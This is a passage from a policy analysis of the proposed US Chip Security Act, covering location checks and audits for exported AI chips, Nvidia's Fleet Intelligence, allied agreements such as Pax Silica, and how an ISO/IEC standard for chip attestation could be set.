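The bill began in May 2025 as a requirement for location verification. Another draft followed in July 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, reportedly by 42 votes to 0. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan proposed adding similar language to the House defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is the fullest guide to what the Act might contain, though the final version may differ.

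| Text | What exported chips would need | Deadline after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | Location verification | 180 days |
| March 2026, committee version | A chip security mechanism that can reveal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" | One year |
| June 2026, proposed amendment | A chip security mechanism that can reveal diversion, to the extent consistent with the Commerce Department's recommendations | One year |
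| December 2026, final defence bill | Location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Eastland | Unknown on 4 December |

The change in what chips would need is more important than the doubled deadline. A "chip security mechanism" can be a physical audit, so a chip could comply without containing any new technology. The June text also replaced "to the maximum extent practicable" with a reference to recommendations the Commerce Department would make, which gives the department more control over how strict the requirement is. If its report recommended only annual audits, it could be hard to argue that the law required more.

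Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. This is plausible, but Rehman offers no evidence for it. Technical caution could also explain part of the change, since 180 days is very little time to write a rule, build a network of landmark servers and update chips worldwide.

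#### What would count as a mechanism?

The June amendment lists these options:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer has permission to keep the chips.
- Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US company, one of its subsidiaries or another organisation that the Commerce Department considers reliable. US companies and their subsidiaries would have to certify that they continuously control the chips, from operation and repair to disposal.
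- Ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
- Another mechanism, or a combination, that the Commerce Department decides can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a prohibited destination.

The "attestations" in the amendment's second option are company statements signed by a manager, not cryptographic attestations signed by a chip. A US cloud company might use this option for a data centre it runs in Malaysia, while a local operator might need an inspection or a timing check.

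Under the June text, the Commerce Department may require different mechanisms in different regions and from different parties, depending on the risk of diversion and on US foreign policy. This makes sense for enforcement, because checking every buyer as closely as the most suspicious one would waste money. However, the Act might not produce one common method, and two identical chips in the same city could be subject to different checks.

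Describing the bill before the hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that any chip leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The June text would let the Commerce Department require something close to that, but would not oblige it to. Eastland's description of the final bill, "location tracking or inventory monitoring", suggests that the department would still have that choice.

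Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the first option requires "periodic" audits but doesn't say they must be random or unannounced. An owner who expects an inspection every January could borrow chips for the day or prepare dummy servers, as US prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring short-notice visits in its regulations, even if the bill's wording stays the same.

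#### The timetable

The June amendment would require the Commerce Department to study possible mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days of enactment. The department would have to propose a rule within 270 days of enactment and finish it within one year. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, these deadlines would fall on 18 July, 16 September and 20 December 2027.

Rehman considers the timetable far too slow, given how quickly AI is advancing, but notes that the deadlines are upper limits. The later stages, however, look rushed. If the department used all the time available for its report, it would have 60 days to turn its findings into a proposed rule, then 95 days to receive comments, respond to them and write the final version. The comment period alone for the November BIS rule is 60 days.

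In the report, the department would also have to consider whether the US could relax export controls on chips with security mechanisms. BIS offered validated end users a similar bargain in 2025, but here the department would only have to make recommendations.

The first mechanisms would have to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" when the Act became law. A method that was still a laboratory prototype then would probably have to wait for the next stage. Within two years of enactment, and then once a year for three more years, the department would assess whether to improve the mechanisms. After each assessment, it would have up to two years to require the improvements it identified. Stronger requirements could therefore arrive as late as the end of 2033.

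#### What happens when a check fails?

The June amendment would let the Commerce Department require companies to notify BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a prohibited destination. Companies would first get a reasonable time, set by the department, to investigate the problem or repair the mechanism.

The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips to supply this information. This would provide the legal basis for the registry that a timing system needs.

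A company that broke the rules would face the same penalties as for other export-control violations.

#### What the amendment would not require

Several limits address the objections of chipmakers and their customers. Under the June text, nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct" the Commerce Department to require:

- mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch, which disables the chip remotely, or geofencing
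- physical changes to the hardware for location verification
- anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

This wording means that the Act does not order the department to require kill switches or hardware changes, without banning the department from doing so. A separate clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export-control law, so a future administration might argue that it could use those powers to impose a kill switch. A sentence stating that the department "shall not require" one would leave much less room for that argument.

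The same section exempts companies that only manufacture chips. TSMC would not have to comply on behalf of Nvidia, because the obligation would fall on the chip's designer. The requirements would also exclude ordinary central processors, most network-switch chips, and products not designed or marketed for AI data centres.

Chips inside the United States would be exempt too. This spares American customers from reporting to their own government, but a smuggler could buy unmonitored chips there and send them abroad without declaring them. Chipmakers might install the same firmware on every chip they sell, since maintaining two versions would cost more. Domestic chips might then support location checks, although nobody would be running those checks.

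#### The waiver

The Commerce Department could waive any of these requirements, but only after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and reaching three conclusions:

1. The mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness.
2. They are inconsistent with US national security interests.
3. Its other export-control powers have not dealt adequately with the problem of foreign chips that escape the requirement.

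It would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The waiver seems to be for cases where foreign buyers switch to rival chips because those chips lack American checks. An ordinary complaint about compliance costs would not meet all three conditions.

### Fleet Intelligence becomes a condition of sale

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional tool. On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced a requirement meant to make information on some overseas cloud providers' chips available for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

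Nvidia announced at the same time that it will check customer sites after delivery to make sure the chips are still where they should be, and that it will limit the types and number of chips that can go to foreign countries. It has also created a chief compliance officer position, which will report to both Huang and the board.

The site checks are important because Fleet Intelligence, like any software that the customer installs, can't detect chips whose holders don't run it. A company that bought its chips legally and wants to keep its supplier has a good reason to run the program, while someone who received smuggled chips doesn't. But if a customer bought 1,000 chips and only 700 appear in the system, Nvidia knows where to send an inspector.

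Nvidia can also change or abandon this policy at any time. If a customer ignores the requirement, Nvidia can refuse to sell it more chips, but the government can't impose a penalty unless the customer has also broken export-control law. Under the Chip Security Act, failing to comply would itself be a violation.

The two requirements could eventually merge. The June amendment does not specify who must operate a "trusted landmark server", so the Commerce Department could decide that Nvidia's servers qualify. It could also accept Fleet Intelligence under the option for other mechanisms. Nvidia would then meet the new legal requirement largely with a tool it has already built, while AMD and smaller chip designers would have to develop their own or use a different option.

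### The dispute over feasibility and security

Eastland reports that an industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking chips was untested and might be technically infeasible. After the hearing on 3 December, Nvidia promoted Fleet Intelligence as a "new piece of technology" that could track its chips for US government audits. Requiring customers to use a tracking tool makes it difficult to argue that tracking is infeasible.

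The claim that tracking is untested is much stronger. The companies that already use Fleet Intelligence presumably agreed to install it and have little reason to sabotage it. Their experience shows that the software can collect data from many chips, but not how often it would catch a smuggler. The Commerce Department would have time to run at least a small trial, in which people try to cheat, before its 210-day report was due.

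Supporters of the bill have other answers to the claim that the checks are infeasible, such as the early demonstration on Nvidia's H100. One supporter, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, has also cited what Nvidia told him privately as a reason to think they are feasible. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, so the demonstration is better evidence.

A change to the bill also weakens this objection. In May 2025, a chipmaker could argue that Congress was demanding a technology that did not yet work reliably. Under the June text, the Commerce Department could require audits if it found that timing checks were not ready. The main question now is whether the checks are good enough to justify their cost, and the answer will probably differ between a large, well-run data centre in Japan and a new reseller in Malaysia.

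A stronger objection concerns security. In 2025 Nvidia argued that building kill switches or backdoors into its chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way to attack them. A chip that only reports its location is much less dangerous than one that can be shut down remotely, because an attacker who took over the landmark servers could falsify chips' locations but could not shut the chips down.

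Even so, a reporting system creates new risks. It adds firmware that may contain mistakes, and it requires a connection between the chip and an outside server, which some data centres would otherwise not allow. A central record of which companies own which chips, and where they keep them, would also be valuable to spies and thieves.

The June amendment includes safeguards against these risks, but in an odd order. The Commerce Department would have to consult security experts and take account of good security practice for the first set of mechanisms. The amendment explicitly requires an analysis of possible new vulnerabilities only in the later assessments. The first of these is due two years after enactment, when the first mechanisms could already have been in use for a year. The department could do the analysis earlier, and it would be sensible to do so before choosing a method, because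 replacing flawed firmware on hundreds of thousands of chips in other countries would be much harder than delaying the rule by a few months.

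## How can one country's rule become common practice abroad?

A US requirement on exported AI chips would apply abroad immediately, because it is meant to govern chips in foreign data centres. It would become common practice only if people also followed it where US law didn't require them to. Rival chipmakers might build compatible checks, buyers might come to expect them, or other governments might write similar rules. The requirement could spread through export law, a dominant supplier's contracts, large buyers' purchasing conditions or agreements among allied governments.

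### Four channels

#### Export law that follows the goods

Suppose a US exporter sells 1,000 chips to a data centre in Malaysia, and BIS makes location checks a condition of the licence. The data centre accepts the condition to get the chips. If it later sells 200 of them to a firm in Thailand, US law treats the resale as a re-export, which may need a new licence with the same condition. In that case, the Thai firm has to run the checks too, although it has never dealt with an American company. If it refuses, it risks US penalties and may lose access to American chips. Under BIS's foreign direct product rules, US law can also apply to chips made entirely outside the United States, if their makers relied on certain American technology or software.

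The threat works best against companies that expect to need American chips again, unlike a shell company set up for a single shipment. Allied governments may also resent it. According to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026), the Netherlands and France strongly oppose the MATCH Act, a US bill that would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing for Chinese customers. ASML has also joined seven other European companies in a coalition to reduce Europe's dependence on the United States and China, and some of them are exploring a large chip design centre. The coalition has several motives, so it is weak evidence of a backlash against export law. But if Europe designed its own AI chips, Washington would have less control over them than over Nvidia's.

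#### A dominant supplier's contracts and software

Nvidia's requirement that overseas neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence shows how a practice can spread without a law. The supplier adds a condition to its sales terms, and customers accept it because they can't easily buy elsewhere. They install the software, train their staff to use it and build their routines around its reports. Lenders and insurers may start asking for the same reports. A rival chipmaker must then either copy the report format or ask its customers to run two systems.

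A supplier can impose verification requirements by contract much faster than a legislature can by law, but a contract binds only the companies that sign it. Someone who buys used Nvidia chips from a neocloud has no agreement with Nvidia, though export law would still apply to the buyer.

#### Large buyers' purchasing conditions

A cloud company or government agency that buys tens of thousands of chips can refuse any that cannot produce a signed attestation. A supplier that wants the order has to build attestation into its chips. Once it has paid for the design, it can offer the feature to other customers at little extra cost. Smaller buyers can also copy the large buyer's contract.

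But buyers and governments want to know different things. A buyer benefits from knowing that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. It already knows where its data centre is, so a location check mainly helps the regulator. Purchasing conditions are therefore more likely to spread integrity checks than location checks, unless proving a chip's location makes it easier to get a licence. The prospect of easier licensing attracted the Nvidia partner with business in Malaysia to Fleet Intelligence.

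#### Agreements among allied governments

Allied governments might begin by agreeing that chip smuggling is a shared problem. Their officials would then settle on a common method, including which checks count and who may run the landmark servers. Each government would write the method into its own law and agree to accept the others' results.

Negotiating a shared rule with allies is slow, because any government can hold out at any stage. But a shared rule could impose the same duty on chips that contain no American technology, and it would give local inspectors legal authority that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lacks in other countries. It would also combine the allies' buying power. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how far the EU's AI law might spread, puts the combined US and EU share of AI spending at more than 50%.

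### The Brussels effect

The best-known theory of how one jurisdiction's rules spread comes from *The Brussels Effect* (2012), by Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University. According to the theory, companies adapt their products to European Union rules because they can't afford to lose EU customers. Many then sell the same product everywhere to avoid the cost of following several sets of rules. This is the "de facto" Brussels effect. The "de jure" effect occurs when foreign governments adopt similar laws, sometimes because local companies that already comply lobby for them.

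In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) gives five conditions that must all hold for one country's rule to become common practice abroad. AI chips fit some of them much better than others.

1. **A large consumer market.** Companies must be unable to give up the market. The American market for AI chips is large enough, but the Chip Security Act would exempt chips inside the United States, so a company could sell there without complying. US leverage comes from controlling the supply of chips to everyone else.

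2. **Regulatory capacity.** The state needs institutions that can write and enforce detailed rules. BIS has long experience of export licensing but little of location checks, since it never enforced its 2025 condition. The government is also divided about enforcement. By mid-November 2026, President Trump had ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, the third time that year he had authorised such action, according to Business Today. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, reportedly opposed it.

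3. **Strict rules.** If a rule asks for no more than other countries already do, companies have nothing new to adopt abroad. A compulsory signed location check would be much stricter than ordinary export paperwork. An annual inventory might not be. Bradford thinks the United States has been unwilling to regulate strictly since the early 1990s, though she saw signs of a change by 2021. Her argument is mainly about consumer and environmental protection, and Washington has been much readier to restrict advanced chips.

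4. **Targets that cannot move away.** Bradford contrasts consumers, who stay where they are, with capital, which can leave a country when regulation becomes a burden. A company can choose where to build its next data centre, but under a rule that covers exports to every foreign country, choosing Brazil over Malaysia wouldn't help. The more realistic ways out are to buy other chips, possibly Chinese ones, or to rent computing power in the United States.

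5. **Products too costly to make in several versions.** Bradford says this condition does the most work in her theory. The obstacle may be legal, as with a global merger, which companies cannot complete in one country and not another. It may also be technical, or a matter of losing economies of scale. Two chip designs are expensive, but two versions of the firmware are much less so. Nvidia has already designed slower chips for the Chinese market to fit US export limits, so it knows how to sell different products in different countries.

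AI chips therefore only partly meet Bradford's conditions. More importantly, the United States would be using its control over supply, whereas Bradford describes companies following EU rules to gain customers. She contrasts this quiet form of power with economic sanctions. An export control is closer to a sanction because the buyer complies to avoid losing its supply.

When two equally powerful markets have different rules, Bradford expects the stricter regulator to prevail, because a company can satisfy both by making one product that meets the stricter rule. But a buyer choosing between two equally good suppliers has a reason to prefer the one with fewer requirements. A strict US rule on chips can spread while American chips are much better than the alternatives, but its strictness becomes a disadvantage as the alternatives improve.

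China may offer a closer comparison. Bradford says Beijing has exported its standards by building infrastructure abroad, which she thinks works differently from the Brussels effect. Verification firmware would similarly spread with the equipment.

The US could also use access to chips to influence foreign laws. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* describes a "conditionality channel", in which trade requirements and economic pressure lead other countries to adopt equivalent rules. This looked implausible for the EU's AI law in 2022, but it is much easier to imagine for chips, since the US could offer simpler licensing to countries that ran their own checks.

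### One version or two?

Suppose a chipmaker has to build a location check into some of its chips. Should it put the same check in the rest? If it does, it avoids maintaining a second version, but it pays a little more for each chip and may lose customers who dislike the check. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* sets out this choice as a comparison of profits. In simplified form, one version is more profitable when

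*N* × *c* + *L* < *D*

Here *N* is the number of chips the rule doesn't cover, *c* is the extra cost of making each of them comply, *L* is the profit lost because buyers leave, and *D* is the cost of maintaining a second version. The cost of developing the check is missing because the company pays it either way.

Suppose a chipmaker sells 500,000 unregulated chips, and adding the required check to them would cost $10 per chip, or $5 million in total. A second firmware version without the check would cost $20 million to write, test and keep secure. If no customers leave, using one version for all chips saves $15 million, and the 500,000 chips have the check even though no law requires it.

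Now suppose that 2% of those buyers, accounting for 10,000 chips, switch to another supplier. If the company would have made $15,000 on each chip, it loses $150 million, so making two versions becomes far cheaper than making one.

A single version would stop being worthwhile if the company lost more than about 0.2% of these sales, or 1,000 chips. If no buyers left, it would stay worthwhile until the cost of compliance rose from $10 to $40 per chip. The profit on one chip in this example is 1,500 times the cost of adding the check, so whether buyers have a good alternative matters much more than the engineering cost.

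#### Where could the buyers go?

If every supplier includes the check, a buyer gains nothing by switching, and *L* falls towards zero. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* argues that a market with a few large companies is more likely to produce a Brussels effect, partly because those companies can more easily settle on the same strategy. The AI chip market is an extreme example. But if AMD offered chips without the check to customers the rule doesn't cover, Nvidia might have to do the same.

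Some buyers could also prefer the checked version. Bradford notes that companies sometimes follow strict rules everywhere because it improves their reputation. A neocloud that expects to need more export licences might choose chips whose location can be verified. If the check attracted more customers than it drove away, *L* would be negative, and selling a single version could be the better choice even with high engineering costs.

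#### How deep in the product is the change?

A second version of a chip costs more if it separates from the first early in the design, which *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* calls "early forking". If the check needed new circuits, a chipmaker would have to design and test two chips, which could cost far more than $20 million. If the check were only a firmware setting, staff could switch it off before shipping at almost no cost.

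Light requirements are easy to introduce but may not spread on their own. The 2022 study predicted that the transparency rules in the EU's AI law would have only a very weak effect abroad, because a company can comply by showing EU customers a notice that they are talking to a chatbot and leave the product unchanged elsewhere. A location check may likewise be easy to leave out of chips that the Chip Security Act doesn't cover, because the June text of the act does not direct the Commerce Department to require hardware changes.

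### Domestic exemptions and audits

The Chip Security Act's exemption for domestic chips would divide the market, leaving mostly chips sold in the United States unregulated. Chipmakers would already need to know which chips were going abroad, so making a separate version for each market would add less administrative work.

Even if the chipmaker shipped the same firmware everywhere, the feature would spread at home without being used. If Congress later removed the exemption, the chipmaker could activate the check on its newer chips.

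The exemption also makes the rule harder to present as a model. EU rules apply to products sold in Europe, including those made by European companies, and Bradford thinks the EU's legitimacy matters when other governments decide whether to copy its rules. An Indian or Emirati official could reasonably ask why chips in Mumbai or Abu Dhabi should report to an American server when chips in Texas don't have to. US officials could answer that the rule targets smuggling out of countries that import US chips, but this argument gives those countries little reason to apply the same checks to their own chips.

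A rule that allows audits could change normal practice in dozens of countries without changing the chips themselves. If the final Act lets companies choose between audits and timing checks, many may choose audits. Accounting firms would then develop checklists, data centres would keep inventories in a common format, and export lawyers would write standard clauses for sales contracts.

Annual audits might not be a bad practice to spread abroad for export enforcement. An auditor can count chips from any manufacturer, including older ones without a suitable root of trust, so another country could adopt the practice without relying on Nvidia's keys. A regulation's procedures can also be influential. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the most important international effect of the EU's AI law may come from how its conformity assessments are designed. But annual audits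 would do little to prepare for an agreement between rival states, which would probably need more frequent evidence than an inspector could provide. They would also leave chipmakers with less reason to agree on a technical specification.

### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, is an obvious place for allied governments to discuss chip checks. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration that month, according to VOA. The EU joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

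The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a statement of shared aims and intentions. Its members hope to work together in areas that include computing power and semiconductors. In the passage closest to export controls, they endorse cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, so each government would enforce its own. The declaration creates no common rule and contains nothing about verifying a chip's location, identity or use.

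NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduced a firmer version, which referred to "coordinating the enforcement" of members' policies against control by "countries or entities of concern". The copy on the Lithuanian government's website omits both phrases. That copy is undated, but later Pax Silica documents repeat its milder wording. If members weakened even a general sentence about enforcement, they may find it hard to agree on a compulsory check for chips.

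#### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign the following week, but it is not clear whether they did.

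The full text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), mostly defines what the signatories want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, knowledge and components that are essential to AI supply chains and would give hostile actors a meaningful advantage if stolen or illicitly transferred. "Critical infrastructure" includes the ports, communications networks and energy systems that those supply chains depend on. The signatories call safeguarding both "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups.

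The declaration does not mention chip verification either, and it has no common list of controlled goods, no deadline and no penalty. VOA reported that the signatories say they will work together to stop the smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security, but the text is weaker. "Illicit transfer" appears only in the definition of a sensitive technology, and the text doesn't require any government to take a particular step against such transfers. A smuggled AI chip would fit the definition, so the signatories could use the declaration as a basis for later work on chip checks.

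The State Department has proposed five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and another on AI security and resilience. Either could take up verification. An analysis from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that Pax Silica needs standards for its members to sell AI products in each other's markets, and that it could create a de facto global zone for AI regulation. But many governments in the partnership have also said they prefer light regulation. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration in June that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI rules.

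Washington has meanwhile continued to act alone. BIS released its remote-access rule on the day of the signing (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). With it, BIS announced a new licence requirement for chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which both signed the pact on shared security. According to the Atlantic Council, the two countries had already objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed them in its second tier. Both might welcome verification if it brought easier access to chips, but they have less reason to adopt it if the licences stay just as hard to get.

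#### Checking cargo in Panama

In August 2026 the State Department also invited applications to build "Silicon Highway", a system for verifying shipments that would begin in Panama. It would combine customs declarations, shipping records and other data, use cryptography for verification, and let qualifying cargo through more quickly. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports a proposed commitment of up to $50 million, which would also cover possible expansion to other countries. The outlet could not confirm an award as of 17 November.

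The department left applicants to propose their own technical standard for the system. If the project goes ahead and other countries join, the winning company's design could become a de facto standard for checking sensitive cargo. Customs officers could then check a shipment of chips bound for a data centre against its paperwork, but the system would not show whether the chips stayed there.

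## How does a technical specification become a formal international standard?

A technical specification becomes a formal international standard when enough national standards bodies vote for it. For computing, most of those votes take place in JTC 1, a joint committee of ISO and IEC. ISO (2026) announced in May that a single set of rules would govern this work from 5 October 2026. Under these rules, a committee that writes a standard itself has three years to reach the final vote. It can also adopt a document that another organisation has already finished, which could take about half a year.

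### From a company's interface to a consortium document

If Nvidia published the interface that its chips use to exchange messages with a landmark server, AMD could copy it, but Nvidia could change it in its next release or hold patents on it. AMD would have more reason to use the interface if Nvidia gave it to an industry consortium in which both companies had a say over changes.

ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) acknowledges that many new computing standards start in consortia. Companies often see consortia as faster and easier to work in, and most consortia publish their documents free of charge. Some later bring their specifications to JTC 1 because becoming an international standard gives a specification more acceptance and legitimacy abroad. That would be especially useful for a check on a chip's location, because a government that distrusts American chipmakers won't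 be reassured by an agreement among several of them.

Patents could complicate the move from specification to standard. The committee's rulebook, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (the current edition is ISO/IEC (2026)), tells proposers to ask patent holders whether they would license their inventions on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms to applicants "throughout the world". For a chip verification standard, those applicants could include Chinese chipmakers. An American patent holder would want to know whether export-control law allowed it to grant them licenses.

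### Writing a standard in committee

A national body, or one of several other organisations, can start the ordinary process by proposing a new project. The draft then goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | The committee explores an idea that isn't ready for a formal proposal | Up to 24 months |
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start the project | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees |
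| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | No fixed period |
| Committee | National bodies comment until the chair finds a consensus | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft | 12 weeks |
| Approval | They vote on the final text, unless the enquiry vote led to no technical changes | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish the standard | Up to 6 weeks |

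The usual lengths of the comment period, the three votes and publication add up to 44 weeks. Most of the remaining time is spent writing and arguing. *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission* (Newberry, 2023) put the whole process at 24 to 36 months under the previous rules.

The new rules automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, although the committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. A project that began in January 2027 might not reach its final vote until January 2030, or January 2031 with the full extension. Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, the US Commerce Department would have to finish its rule about a year after enactment. The first American requirement would therefore probably come before any standard written this way, and chipmakers would already have built something to satisfy it.

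#### Getting a project started

A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members who vote. In a committee as large as JTC 1, at least five of the members in favour must also nominate experts to do the work. Finding those experts could be harder than winning the vote, because few countries have engineers who understand both attestation and network timing. The committee can ask for an exception if very few members have the necessary expertise.

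The proposers must also consider whether one standard could work in major markets worldwide. ISO/IEC tells committees not to favour the characteristics or requirements of particular countries, and to stop a project if it cannot achieve "global relevance". A standard for proving that a chip is outside China would have little chance of approval. A method for showing which country a chip is in, with a stated level of confidence, would be easier to defend, since each government could decide which countries to restrict.

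The rules allow options where national laws differ. A standard could, for example, let each country choose who operates its landmark servers, but such options must be a minority of the requirements.

#### Who votes?

Each country has one national body and one vote. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the United States, and DIN represents Germany. BIS and Nvidia have no vote, so they would have to persuade ANSI's members or send experts to the working group. National bodies usually form their positions in specialist committees at home. DIN, for example, assigns *ISO/IEC DIS 11889-1*, a draft on security chips, to a German committee for information security, cybersecurity and privacy.

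Countries that want an active role in a committee register as participating members, which obliges them to vote. Others can register as observers. In November 2025, JTC 1 had 47 participating members and 58 observers. Participants at its May 2026 meeting included the United States, China, Russia and India (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

Before the formal votes, the committee seeks consensus, which doesn't require unanimity. Its leaders must try to resolve sustained opposition from any important group, but no such group has a veto. Once the draft goes to a formal vote, the count alone decides whether it passes.

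### Counting the votes

A draft passes the enquiry vote if it meets two conditions:

- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all the votes cast are against.

The second condition includes votes from observers and from national bodies outside the committee. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count toward either condition. The same conditions apply to the final approval vote.

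If 30 participating members vote 21 to 9 for a location standard and 6 observers also vote in favour, the draft passes with no votes to spare. The table shows what would happen if one country acted differently, assuming that every other vote against comes with technical comments.

| Change | Participating members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 30 (70%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | Passes |
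| A participating member switches from yes to no | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 10 of 36 (27.8%) | Fails |
| A participating member abstains instead of voting yes | 20 of 29 (69%) | 9 of 35 (25.7%) | Fails |
| An observer doesn't vote | 21 of 30 (70%) | 9 of 35 (25.7%) | Fails |
| An opponent gives no technical reason | 21 of 29 (72.4%) | 8 of 35 (22.9%) | Passes |

The observers' six votes decide the outcome here. Without them, 9 of 30 votes (30%) would be against. Supporters of a chip standard would therefore have to win over countries that took no part in writing it, including some that host data centres but make no advanced chips.

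No single country can block a standard. If all 47 of JTC 1's participating members voted and nobody else did, 12 votes against would block a draft. If every observer also voted, all in favour, it would take 16 votes against, which would leave the draft with support from less than two-thirds of the participating members. In a subcommittee with fewer members, fewer votes against would be enough.

An objection that the United States already controls too many chips would not count as technical, but a delegation could object that the draft gives no way to detect a landmark server that reports false times. Most political worries about the checks have a technical side, so the rule would probably exclude few votes from determined opponents.

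When several committees write a standard together, the choice of lead committee also affects how votes are counted. According to JSA, the Japanese Standards Association, only the lead committee's participating members count towards the two-thirds condition. Participating members of the other committees count only towards the limit on votes against.

### Adopting a finished document

The new Adoption Process replaces two older fast routes, including PAS transposition, which JTC 1 used for consortium documents. A consortium can apply to become a Recognized Submitter. It gets this status for two years if two-thirds of the participating members who vote agree in an eight-week ballot, and it can later extend the status by five years at a time.

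For each document, the committee first holds a four-week vote on whether to consider it. The 12-week enquiry vote follows, with the same two conditions as before. Publication takes up to six weeks, for a total of up to 22 weeks, plus time for paperwork between the steps.

Preparing the document can take much longer than voting on it. In 2023 the consortium OASIS began submitting its format for security advisories, which tell users about product flaws, to JTC 1. The committee registered the draft only in August 2024, and OASIS's *CSAF submission at ISO/IEC JTC 1 registered, balloting expected soon* (2024) predicted that the ballot would take another two to three months.

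Any participating member can propose an existing document "from any source", not just a consortium, as long as the organisation that published it agrees. ANSI could therefore propose Nvidia's interface directly. It would have to show that the interface didn't conflict with an existing international standard, and other countries might ask why they should adopt one company's design.

The fast route allows little negotiation. National bodies can comment, but they can't vote yes on condition that the text changes. If the chair decides after a successful vote that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends. The document can then go through the ordinary process only if its sponsor chose that option at the start.

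This could be a serious problem for a location check. India might accept the timing method but want Indian landmark servers, while Brazil might want a second signature on each chip's certificate. They could propose new wording in a working group, but an adoption vote would require them to accept or reject the whole document. A consortium that wanted broad support would do better to consult them before submitting its text.

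### From publication to law

Once ISO and IEC publish a standard, national bodies may republish it as a national standard. This makes the standard easier for local companies to find and use, though it stays voluntary until a law or regulation cites it.

European legislation already refers to one set of JTC 1 standards, the ISO/IEC 30134 series, which defines measures of how efficiently data centres use energy and other resources. An international organisation can also make a standard compulsory in its own field. JTC 1 revised its standards for the biometric data in passports at the request of the International Civil Aviation Organization, and the new versions will be mandatory from 2030.

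The US National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be impractical or illegal. If a suitable location standard existed, the Commerce Department would need a reason to write its own. The department will probably have to write rules before such a standard exists, so the better opportunity may come during the later reviews in the June text of the Chip Security Act, when it could replace its early technical rules with a reference to a published standard.

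### Which parts already exist?

A working group could start from existing specifications. These cover much of the attestation process, and some AI chips already use them.

| Specification | Owner | Function | Status | Use in AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation architecture (RATS) | Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Defines the roles in attestation and how evidence passes between them | Published in 2023 as an informational document | Nvidia's attestation service reports its results in a related IETF format |
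| Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) | DMTF, a consortium for computer management standards | Defines the messages for requesting certificates and signed measurements from a device | Published consortium specification | Nvidia's H100 uses it |
| Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) | Trusted Computing Group | Derives a device's keys from a built-in secret and its firmware | Family of published consortium specifications | Part of Caliptra's design |
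| Caliptra | CHIPS Alliance, an open hardware project | Provides a root of trust that chip designers can build into their products | Open-source hardware and firmware | AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project |

These specifications can work together. Caliptra can be the root of trust inside the chip. DICE combines the chip's secret with a hash of the firmware to create a new secret, from which the chip derives its keys, so different firmware produces different keys. SPDM carries the certificate and the signed measurements out of the chip, and the IETF's architecture describes how a verifier checks them and passes on the result.

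Two chips can use all four specifications and still be incompatible, because each specification leaves choices open. For example, one maker might report a single hash for all its firmware while another reports twenty, so a verifier would need separate instructions for each. A company's support for Caliptra also doesn't mean that all of its AI chips contain it.

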